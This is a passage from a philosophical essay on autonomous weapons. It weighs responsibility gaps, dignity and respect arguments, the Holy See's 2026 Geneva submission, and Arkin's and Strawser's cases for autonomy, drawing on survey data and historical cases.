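Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. A regulator decides how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses after rainfall that occurs once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the extra money needed to make it survive such rain could do more good elsewhere. They call the required reliability the "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, the regulator would decide how often it may attack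 people it should not, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions the standard covers.

Simpson and Müller set two moral requirements for this standard. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They write about civilians, but the same requirements can apply to surrendering soldiers, who also have a right not to be attacked. If human troops would wrongly shoot 20 of every 1,000 people who tried to surrender, a drone that shot 5 would meet the first requirement. If a better camera could reduce the number to 2, the drone would fail the second, and the officials who approved it without that camera would be to blame.

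One objection is that this is unfair, because the drones remove the danger to the soldiers of the state using them while enemy civilians still bear some risk. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of a dam above a village. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown than before it was built. This is a good reply if the drones replace soldiers who would have attacked anyway. It fails if cheap drones lead the army to attack places it would otherwise have left alone, because the people there were in no danger before. Simpson and Müller acknowledge separately that the weapons might make war too likely.

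Neither a short record without mistakes nor a single wrongful killing proves whether a weapon meets its standard. To decide whether anyone is to blame for the eleven deaths, investigators would need records of many other encounters, including those in which the drone did not fire.

Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties. If we apply this test to wrongful deaths, however, an army can do worse on it by being more careful. Suppose a weapon wrongly kills 100 people, 90 through someone's negligence and ten through nobody's fault. If better training and testing had prevented the 90 negligent deaths, the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame would have been 100% instead of 10%, even though 90 fewer people would have died.

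The families of those ten people are still entitled to an explanation. The officials who chose the acceptable failure rate can explain their choice, even if they did nothing wrong, and they may also owe the families compensation. Simpson and Müller think the same of a company that sells a valuable malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

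Taddeo and Blanchard propose that people could close the gap by accepting responsibility voluntarily. They think it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she intended it, helped cause it and understood what might follow. These conditions are hard to meet when a weapon is unpredictable, but someone who knows this can still make what Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit" by deciding to use the weapon and agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever it does.

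They say the person who takes responsibility must understand both the technology and the place where the army will use it, and must be free to refuse. Responsibility cannot simply come with a rank, because the army might then use whoever holds that rank as a scapegoat.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow this gamble only for non-lethal weapons, such as a system meant to disable equipment. They think nobody may gamble with other people's lives, even someone willing to take the blame. Even enemy soldiers, they argue, accept only the risk that a person will kill them intentionally, not the risk that a machine will do so unexpectedly. That seems too strict, because artillery crews also take chances with people's lives, and most people accept this if the risk is small enough and there is a good reason for it. Taddeo and Blanchard would have to explain why an autonomous weapon with a known, lower error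 rate is worse than artillery.

Agreeing to take responsibility also seems to make less difference than they suggest. If the colonel ignores the warning in the manual, she is to blame whether or not she signed a statement. If the engineers hid the fault from her, signing would not make her the right person to blame. Signing could still be useful, since an officer who expects to answer for any deaths has a strong reason to ask how the drone responds to surrender. But an officer whose career depends on signing is not very free to refuse.

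### Blaming the nearest person

People may be quick to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, press coverage focused on human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video looking down before the crash, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it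 in time, were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

Something similar could happen to a corporal who supervises the colonel's drone and 29 others. She has a button that stops an attack, but the drone fires four seconds after it detects the soldiers, while she is looking at another screen. The people who decided that one corporal could watch 30 drones had far more control over what happened than she did. But the video clearly shows the raised rifles, and anyone who watches it afterwards knows where to look, so they could easily conclude that she should have pressed the button.

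Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators could not see anything wrong, and months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. An army could likewise investigate a drone's design, testing and staffing before it names anyone as responsible.

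Elish's cases support Sparrow's fear that armies will blame officers unfairly, but they also show that blaming the wrong person does not mean no one is responsible. Adding a human supervisor may not make responsibility easier to assign. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that it can be harder to divide responsibility for a decision made jointly by a person and a computer than for one made by a fully autonomous weapon. In the Minab school strike, for example, a human reportedly made the final decision, yet it is still unclear who should answer for the deaths.

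### Blame, crime and compensation

A court may be unable to convict someone who is morally to blame. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, though legal systems differ on whether recklessness is enough. An official who carelessly approves an untested drone may deserve serious blame without having committed a war crime.

Under command responsibility, commanders can be liable for subordinates' war crimes that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility by dividing decisions among developers, operators and the machine. The principle is also hard to apply because a drone cannot commit a crime for which its commander could be liable. But dividing a decision among several people does not absolve them all. Schulzke argues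 in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem, since armies already divide responsibility between ranks.

A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. According to a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2023), states must also prevent and suppress violations of humanitarian law, a duty that debates about autonomous weapons have mostly neglected.

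The colonel's case shows how the three can differ. The legal entries in the table are rough, because the outcome would depend on the court and the exact facts.

| Before the attack | Moral blame | Criminal liability | State responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colonel knew of the fault and expected a surrender | The colonel | A strong case against the colonel | Likely |
| The engineers hid the fault | The engineers | Possible, though perhaps not for a war crime | Likely |
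| Nobody tested the drone's response to surrender | The officials who approved it, and the colonel if she knew | Doubtful without intent or knowledge | Likely |
| The drone passed thorough tests and the colonel used it properly | Perhaps nobody | Unlikely | Disputed, though the state could still pay compensation |

A state can compensate victims even when no one goes to prison. Nobody was prosecuted after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability.

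Victims may find it hard to get even this much. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, quotes Peter Asaro as saying, "You don’t really have liability in war." He says the US military could sue a supplier over a faulty product, but that would not help the family of someone the product killed. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* adds that even a successful lawsuit might not deter future harm or give victims the justice that punishment provides.

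States could reduce some of these problems by making themselves strictly liable for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons, so that families would receive compensation without having to prove fault. Simpson and Müller note that strict legal liability does not imply moral blame. Strict liability might also encourage states to buy safer weapons. But a rich state could treat the payments as a cost of war, so it would still need criminal law for people like the reckless colonel.

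### Whether better weapons would remove the objection

*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) presents the responsibility gap as an objection in principle, unlike worries about proliferation or abuse by states. Sparrow's argument is an objection of this kind because he thinks the gap widens as machines become more autonomous, so more intelligent machines would make the problem worse.

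But a machine can become more reliable without becoming more independent. If the colonel's drone always recognised surrender and never attacked anyone unlawfully, it would cause no wrongful deaths to answer for. The colonel could also answer for the lawful deaths, because she chose to attack those enemy soldiers and the drone did what she intended. By this test, the objection depends on how often the weapon fails, how well people understand those failures and whether the army has made someone responsible for preventing them.

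A drone will probably never be perfect, so there would still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. These deaths are a reason for caution, but they do not by themselves justify banning autonomous weapons, because artillery and bridges can cause such deaths too. The objection is much stronger against a weapon that nobody has tested to see whether it recognises surrender, or one that can change its behaviour after the tests. A state that uses such a weapon cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody foresaw the result, since it chose to use the weapon without finding out how it would behave.

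Someone might accept all this and still think the eleven soldiers' families have a complaint that no inquiry or payment could answer. If the complaint is that no person looked at those men and decided they should die, it is the argument from dignity, which is about letting a machine decide, not about the lack of anyone to blame.

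## Whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill

Some philosophers think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even when the weapon is reliable and the attack goes exactly as planned. They would object, for example, if a drone searched an area by itself, recognised the uniform of an enemy sergeant asleep in a trench, and killed him instantly with an explosion that harmed no one else. The sergeant would be a lawful target, because humanitarian law lets armies attack enemy combatants even while they sleep, and the colonel who released the drone would answer for the attack.

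People who think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill disagree about why. The argument from dignity is that a human should have considered whether the person being killed should die. The argument from respect is that killing in war is acceptable only within a certain relation between people, and that a machine cannot take the killer's place in it. The argument from right reasons is that soldiers should kill only for good moral reasons, and that a machine has no reasons at all. Campaigners often merge these arguments, but each has its own premises.

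### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought the decision to kill so serious that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. He argued that a machine cannot do justice to that decision because it is "bloodless and without morality or mortality". When a drone picks out the sergeant, nobody who understands death has considered whether he should die. Heyns concluded that this may amount to treating him as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes these passages to reject them.

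Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of due process. Suppose two defendants receive the same, deserved sentence, one from a judge who read the file and the other from a clerk who drew it out of a hat. The second defendant has a complaint even though the sentence was right. But the comparison fits the sergeant less well, because he is a lawful target as a member of the enemy's army, and a human soldier would not have given him a hearing either. It fits better when a police robot makes the decision, or when the target is a man with a rifle who might be a farmer.

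Heyns accepted that machines might be more accurate than people. In a 2013 UN report, he wrote that there could be an obligation to use them if they could comply with humanitarian law better than humans. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a human must make every decision to kill.

### Respect

Sparrow makes the argument from respect in *Robots and Respect*. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". It should express an attitude to him that he could recognise, not just a response to the situation. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant before shooting acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be shot. If a machine chooses the target, this relation between people seems to be missing, because no person decides whether that man lives or dies.

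Sparrow raises a strong objection to this himself. Unless the machine is a moral agent, we can see it as a tool that the colonel uses to kill. She does not know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know whom it will kill either. A mine's victim is not even determined until someone steps on it. If the people who use these weapons can stand in the right relation to their victims, so can the colonel.

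Sparrow therefore turns to what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man feels nothing, because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill someone as a similar kind of contempt, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. On this view, the colonel does have a relation of disrespect with the sergeant.

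This also gives Sparrow an answer to people who point out that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether a crewed helicopter or an autonomous drone fires it. If the drone is the colonel's means of killing, she kills by releasing the drone rather than by firing a missile, so we have to judge the release.

Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer". The objection would still hold however much the machine improved, but it would fail if public feeling changed. He accepts that revulsion could fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, though he suspects it will grow instead.

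Public feeling may also rest on factual mistakes. Some people may object to killer robots because they expect them to hit the wrong targets, but people can be horrified by a mutilated corpse without any such belief. To test Sparrow's claim, a pollster would have to ask about a drone as reliable as the one that killed the sergeant. Opinion on AI weapons also shifted in Gallup's poll when Americans imagined another country developing them, and few people would change their minds about mutilating corpses for that reason.

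### Right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When his country goes to war against that group for a just cause, he enlists, and he obeys every rule. They think there is something wrong with sending him, even though he kills only lawful targets, because he does not kill for the reasons that justify the killing. A machine could obey every rule too, but they argue that it cannot act for moral reasons, so sending one is morally worse than sending a decent soldier, even if exactly the same people die.

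The colonel has reasons, even though an autonomous weapon, like a bullet, has none. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that the weapon is "not totally inert", because armies build it to do a soldier's job of choosing between targets. Heller answers that the weapon follows a rule rather than making a decision. For example, it might fire when a camera image matches a stored image with more than 95% probability. The people who wrote and activated that rule decided to kill whoever matched it.

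Heller seems right that somebody decided to kill, but that person never decided to kill the sergeant in particular. Sparrow faced the same question of whether this matters with the cruise missile. Purves and Jenkins later wrote with Michael Skerker that it was "questionable" whether an autonomous weapon that was not a full moral agent could sever the relation between the target and the person who deploys it. If the relation survives, it is hard to see why the colonel's reasons for the attack shouldn't count too.

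### The same arguments applied to other weapons

An argument against autonomous weapons may prove too much if it applies equally to weapons that almost everyone accepts. The table gives a rough result for each case.

| Weapon | Dignity | Respect | Right reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sniper's rifle | No objection | No objection | Depends on the sniper's motives |
| Cruise missile fired at a headquarters | An objection only if someone must consider each victim | No objection | Depends on the officer's motives |
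| Artillery fired at an unseen position | The same as for the missile | No objection | Depends on the officer's motives |
| Landmine | An objection | Many people feel uneasy | An objection only if the mine "decides" |
| Autonomous weapon that attacks people | An objection | An objection if people see its use as contempt | An objection only if the weapon "decides" |
| Autonomous weapon that attacks only empty vehicles | No objection | No objection | No objection |

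The sniper most easily meets the requirement set by the argument from dignity, since he looks at one man and decides to shoot him. But he may be the racist in the earlier example. Most people would condemn his character but would not think his lawful shots wronged the soldiers they hit. Armies do not check their snipers' motives before each shot, so they have never tried to meet the standard this argument sets.

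If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, it rules out much of modern war. Heller points to bombs dropped from 25,000 feet and to "signature strikes", in which drone pilots attack groups of unidentified men who behave like terrorists. It would also rule out shelling a wood where the enemy is probably hiding. These attacks become acceptable if dignity requires only that an officer consider a particular place and the people likely to be there.

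In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), which Heller quotes, the ICRC proposed roughly this kind of requirement, calling for a direct link between the user's intention and the outcome. An officer who orders an immediate attack on a particular armoured vehicle at a particular street corner intends that specific attack. The user of an autonomous weapon may know only that it will hit some vehicle of a certain type, somewhere within several square kilometres, in the next few hours.

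Heller replies that militaries have long used weapons and tactics with the same feature. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. In "barrage fire," soldiers fill an area with fire instead of aiming at a specific target.

These examples show that a lack of specific intention is not unique to autonomous weapons. But intentions can be more or less specific. A drone that searches one trench for ten minutes resembles a barrage, since the officer has judged that the enemy is there now. A drone that searches a valley for three days is more like a minefield, because the officer who released it could not have considered who would be there on the third day. The ICRC's argument is therefore a good reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search,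 but not to reject every weapon that selects people.

A supporter of the argument from dignity could also accept that it applies to older weapons and that some of them are wrong too. Sparrow notes that comparing autonomous weapons with familiar ones might make people more uncomfortable with the familiar ones. Many states have already given up anti-personnel mines. This answer is consistent, but it turns an objection to autonomous weapons into an objection to impersonal killing in general.

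Unlike shells, autonomous weapons sort people. Software compares each person with a profile, and the weapon attacks those who match. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that this reduces the victim to a "data point". But suppose a trench contains eight soldiers and a medic, whom the law protects. A shell would kill all nine, while a good enough drone would kill only the soldiers. It is hard to believe that using the drone would show the soldiers less respect than using the shell, merely because the drone distinguishes them from the medic.

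The three arguments are objections to killing by machine, not to autonomy itself, so none of them applies to a weapon that attacks only empty vehicles. An army would still have to be confident that the vehicles were empty, but that depends on how accurate the weapon is.

A crewed tank is a harder case. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on targeting people that would still allow attacks on crewed tanks, which are military by nature. But if someone must consider the sergeant's death, the same is true of the crew's deaths. The argument from dignity gives no reason to treat tanks differently, though there are good practical reasons to do so, since a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant.

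### Whether the target loses anything

The sergeant dies in his sleep, so he never learns what killed him. Heller points out that even a victim who sees a bomb coming usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine released it. Ozlem Ulgen cites data from Yemen as evidence that people suffer more psychological harm when machines target them than when soldiers do, but those machines were piloted drones, so the data are not evidence that people would mind autonomy.

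Some people might prefer to be killed by a machine rather than a person. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a victim who faces a human killer may feel more anguish because the killer could take pity and doesn't. Jens David Ohlin notes that a machine would not kill out of racial or religious hatred, though its designers could build in a bias.

These points concern what the victim experiences, but people can lose things without noticing. The defendant whose sentence was drawn from a hat loses a fair hearing even if he never finds out. The sergeant may have lost the chance that someone would look at him and decide not to shoot.

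### Real soldiers and mercy

Heller thinks arguments like these compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and reliably acts on his judgement. In a firefight, Heller writes, most soldiers simply want to survive and few think about the meaning of taking a life. Being far from danger does not guarantee reflection either. One drone pilot described remote combat as "like a video game".

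He makes the same criticism of two related claims. One is that a killer should bear the psychological burden of killing. Many soldiers do not feel that burden, and several studies have found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. The colonel who releases an autonomous drone may feel a burden too. The other is that soldiers may kill only if they risk their own lives, which would make it wrong for bomber crews and most snipers to kill. Heller also cites Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks.

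This is a strong reply to the claim that soldiers usually kill thoughtfully, but a weaker one to the claim that they ought to. Sparrow argues that we can require soldiers to obey the rules of war perfectly, even though they seldom do, because they are able and free to obey them. A soldier who kills without thinking has failed to do something that he could have done and a machine could not. Still, a government has to choose between the soldiers and machines it has, and an ideal that its soldiers rarely meet will not help the people they shoot at.

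Mercy is the best example of what a human might add. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, though it would have been lawful. A drone that recognised the man as an enemy soldier would have fired.

Heller gives three replies to the claim that machines are dangerous because they lack compassion. First, he argues that soldiers do not need compassion to comply with humanitarian law. That is true, but mercy means sparing someone whom the law allows you to kill, so complying with the law cannot replace mercy. Second, he argues that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, a claim that depends on evidence about how soldiers behave. Third, he argues that compassion can have bad results, since the man whom Orwell spared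 might have killed one of Orwell's friends the next day.

Suppose soldiers show mercy to one lawful target in 200. If a drone replaces them, a sergeant who is a lawful target loses a 0.5% chance of being spared. Programmers could restore that chance by making the drone hold its fire at random in one attack in 200, but nobody would call this mercy. If the sergeant still has a complaint, it is that nobody who could see a reason to spare him was able to do so. The possibility of being spared for a reason can matter even if soldiers seldom spare anyone, just as a right of appeal matters to prisoners who will probably lose.

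This seems to be the most convincing form of the argument from dignity, because it identifies something the target loses. But someone killed by a shell or a cruise missile loses it too. The argument therefore counts against autonomous weapons when they replace people who can see their targets, such as snipers, infantry or the pilots of camera-guided drones, but has little force when they replace artillery.

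### Dispassionate killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz draw on the history of systematic killing, much of which was orderly and routine, to argue that autonomous weapons reproduce its moral problems and sometimes make them worse. They dispute the claim, made by some defenders of these weapons, that machines would kill more ethically because they feel no fear or anger. They argue that the weapons make restraint less likely because they encourage users to place less value on the lives of those they target and weaken users' sense that they are moral agents who are doing the killing.

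This is a claim about what the weapons do to the people who use them, so unlike the arguments from dignity and right reasons, it could be refuted by evidence about those people. It also applies to a different range of weapons. An officer who spends the day approving names from a list is a human in the loop, but may still come to think of the people named as entries in a database. Renic and Schwarz's argument may therefore count as much against target-list software as against a drone that fires by itself, but it gives little reason to worry about a weapon that attacks empty vehicles.

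The historical comparison has limits. The worst orderly massacres were wrong mainly because the killers had no right to kill their victims, and they would have been just as wrong if the killers had been furious. A defender of autonomous weapons could say that a weapon restricted to lawful targets is different, but someone can change the restriction. If an officer widens a drone's target profile from men with rifles to all men of military age, the drone can attack the additional men without a soldier looking at them first.

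### The Holy See's submission

In November 2026 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, submitted a paper to a review conference in Geneva for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States discuss autonomous weapons under this 1980 treaty. According to Daniel Payne in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the Holy See argued in the paper that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people". This combines the arguments from dignity and respect.

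The Holy See considers obeying humanitarian law essential but not sufficient, because doing so doesn't settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force to a machine at all. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a summary published by a Latin American church network, the Holy See's paper appeals here to the Martens clause. Under this clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, conduct that no treaty forbids may still violate the "dictates of public conscience". Sparrow also mentions the clause as a possible legal basis for a ban. Appealing to it has the same weakness as his argument from convention, since the public conscience could change.

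The Holy See has also anticipated part of Heller's criticism. In March 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its representative to the UN in Geneva, said that machines "cannot truly think, feel, decide, or be held accountable for their actions" (Vatican News, 2024). Heller would reply that if machines cannot decide, a human must have decided to kill the sergeant, so nobody has delegated the decision. Pope Francis suggested an answer in a speech to G7 leaders that June. He said that a machine can make a technical choice between options, but only humans can decide. He also said that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being", according to CBCEW (2024), the Catholic bishops' conference of England and Wales. On this view, the drone chose the sergeant but no one decided that he should die. This describes the complaint well but does not explain why killing him with a shell would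 be better.

The objection extends beyond fully autonomous weapons. In RIIAL's account, the Holy See wants officers to have a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. If an operation moves too fast for that, the Holy See does not count nominal supervision as control. Some of its other reasons are contingent, such as the risk of programming errors, biased data and unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms.

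A government can accept this position without being Catholic or pacifist. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) points out that the paper does not question the lawfulness of armed defence, although a cardinal said the same week that Pope Leo XIV considers just war theory outdated. The Holy See would prohibit weapons that target people and also any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That could cover even a weapon designed to attack empty vehicles, if it sometimes failed to detect a driver.

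### How much the objection weighs

Even if killing by machine is wrong in itself, other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that if autonomous weapons were expected to reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" the fact that the machines do not act for the right reasons.

Daniele Amoroso and colleagues hold that respect for human dignity is a reason to forbid autonomous weapons, and that no technological improvement could override it. Heller admits that he cannot refute this. People either accept or reject the premise that it is more important to avoid dehumanising someone than to avoid killing someone by mistake.

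Sparrow accepts that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer civilians than human troops do, but he doesn't think that comparison is decisive. An army cannot justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. This is a good reason to demand more of both soldiers and machines, but not to choose soldiers if they kill more civilians than machines do.

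The sergeant dies in either case, and only the manner of his death differs. A woman in a nearby farmhouse might survive if the army sends an accurate drone but die if it sends frightened soldiers. She could reasonably object to a rule that protects the sergeant's dignity but leads to her death. How often armies would face that choice depends on whether the machines endanger fewer bystanders than the soldiers they replace.

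## The moral case for more autonomy

A state may have a moral reason to build accurate drones if they would spare civilians whom frightened soldiers would kill. Supporters of autonomy also appeal to a state's duties to its own soldiers and to an invaded country's right to defend its people.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument that machines would fight more ethically. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he accepts that no robot will behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers.

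He gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It could have better sensors than a person, such as radar that sees through walls. It feels no fear or anger. It need not force new information to fit prior expectations, a mistake that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any abuses it observed, which might deter them.

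Some of these benefits do not require a machine that chooses its own targets. A remotely piloted vehicle can carry the same sensors, its pilot does not need to shoot first in self-defence, and an unarmed camera can record abuses. Machines can also misidentify aircraft, as the Vincennes crew did. The Patriot's computer matched a British Tornado to its broad criteria for a missile.

Arkin also designed software that, according to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, blocks a robot's weapon from firing unless the attack complies with humanitarian law and the mission's orders. The article claims that a drone with this software would not have attacked the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that an American aircraft hit in October 2015, because it would have carried the coordinates of protected sites. But the American investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the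 list of such sites, and a drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too. At Minab, the targeting database listed the school as a military site, so a robot that followed its rules perfectly could still have attacked it.

A robot that feels no hatred can still carry out an order given out of hatred. Arkin's list of motives for killing civilians in war includes revenge and looting, but also genocide and the belief that killing civilians will help win the war. Political leaders often make the decision to kill for the last two reasons. Arkin's software should block such killings, but a government planning a massacre could leave it out.

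Soldiers may also hold back from killing when machines would not. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of 400 soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned the study, but if it is even roughly right, machines would kill many enemy soldiers whom people would have left alive.

### What the Army surveys measured

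Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health survey in Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10% reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines considered torture acceptable to save a comrade's life.

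A second survey a year later found similar results on conduct, and it supports Arkin's view that emotional strain contributes to abuse. The US Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) estimated that 19.1% of junior male soldiers with signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 9.9% of those without. These estimates adjust for how much time the soldiers spent outside their bases.

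Both surveys have serious limits. The Army had not validated the ethics questions, and soldiers may not admit to crimes even anonymously. For the first survey, officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007). For the second, local leaders picked many of the participants, mostly from front-line units. The percentages therefore do not describe the whole army. Sources also disagree on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Arkin's list implies 55%, whereas a later medical paper gives 44%.

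A bigger problem is that none of the survey figures Arkin lists measures how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians, which he needs to know. Kicking a man while searching his house is misconduct, for example, but a drone would not be doing the search. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had helped to murder civilians. But 30 men can witness the same murder, so that study does not show how often soldiers murdered civilians either.

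Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders discussed clips from war films with their troops for 60 to 90 minutes. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

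Warner and colleagues had no untrained brigade for comparison, and soldiers who had just taken the course knew which answers would look good. But if even part of the change was real, a short discussion can reduce misconduct considerably. It would then be unfair to compare the best robot engineers might build with badly trained soldiers.

### What a fair trial would measure

Arkin wrote in 2010 that it was too early to know whether his project would succeed, and that telling combatants from civilians was one of its "daunting problems". Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but the hit rates from Ukraine measure only how often a drone hits its target, not how often it attacks the wrong one. The Ukrainian government's trials with armoured vehicles also do not show that the drones would avoid attacking a school bus.

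In one comparison, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Newer software may do better, and Maven was helping analysts rather than firing weapons. Still, Arkin's claim about open combat needs evidence like this, from people and machines doing the same task.

A fair trial would also have to include remote operators. Suppose 1,000 cars approach a checkpoint and five of them carry bombs. Soldiers at the barrier, remote operators and a robot each stop four of the five. The soldiers also shoot at six harmless cars, the remote operators at three and the robot at two. The robot shoots at four fewer harmless cars than the soldiers do, but moving people out of danger accounts for three of those four, so only the remaining one supports the case for autonomy.

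Testers would need to count the bombs that got through as well, because a robot could avoid shooting civilians by never firing. They would also have to let an opposing team try to fool the robot, and check whether all its copies make the same mistakes. Governments could demonstrate a weapon's performance in realistic tests without revealing its design, as *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes. The tests should depend on the weapon's job. Britain's Brimstone missile needs only to distinguish types of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars, within a set area, but a robot guarding a checkpoint has to make much finer judgements about people.

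### Strawser's duty to soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He thinks a military acting justly has an ethical obligation to use drones instead of crewed aircraft if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". The duty is easy to accept in simple cases, since a commander wrongs a pilot by sending them over enemy guns when a drone would do the job just as well.

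Strawser himself thinks the principled objections to autonomous weapons outweigh the duty. Autonomy also adds little safety for a drone pilot in Nevada, though it adds more for a Ukrainian drone crew who must work near the front, or for infantry who would otherwise have to attack a trench.

The duty also applies only when other things are equal, and they are not if the weapon moves risk from soldiers to civilians. Suppose an army can capture a village with soldiers, losing ten of them and killing five civilians, or with autonomous drones, losing nobody and killing 12 civilians. The drones would reduce total deaths from 15 to 12 but kill seven more civilians.

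Simpson and Müller would reject the drones because they require a weapon to endanger civilians less than human troops would. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why reducing total deaths is not enough. In it, a hazard would kill 40 of 20 million people. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it makes one million of the people five times as likely to die as before. Those people can object that the policy sacrifices their safety for everyone else's, and the villagers could make the same objection to the drones.

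Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin have defended tactics that protect soldiers at some cost to civilians on the other side. But the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale propose that armies recognise the moral equality of non-combatants when they decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable. A commander could apply this by asking whether she would still send the drones if the village were in her own country. If the drones would kill three civilians instead of five, protecting soldiers would no longer conflict with protecting civilians, and Strawser's duty would fully apply.

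More precise weapons can also shift risk onto civilians if they lead to more attacks. An army that makes 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike will kill 40 civilians a month. If autonomous drones halve the average to 0.2 but are so cheap and safe to use that the army makes 300 strikes a month, it will kill 60. The extra strikes might still save lives overall, for example by destroying guns that are shelling a town. A fair comparison would therefore count everyone harmed over a whole campaign, not only the people near each explosion.

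### Riesen's case against a ban

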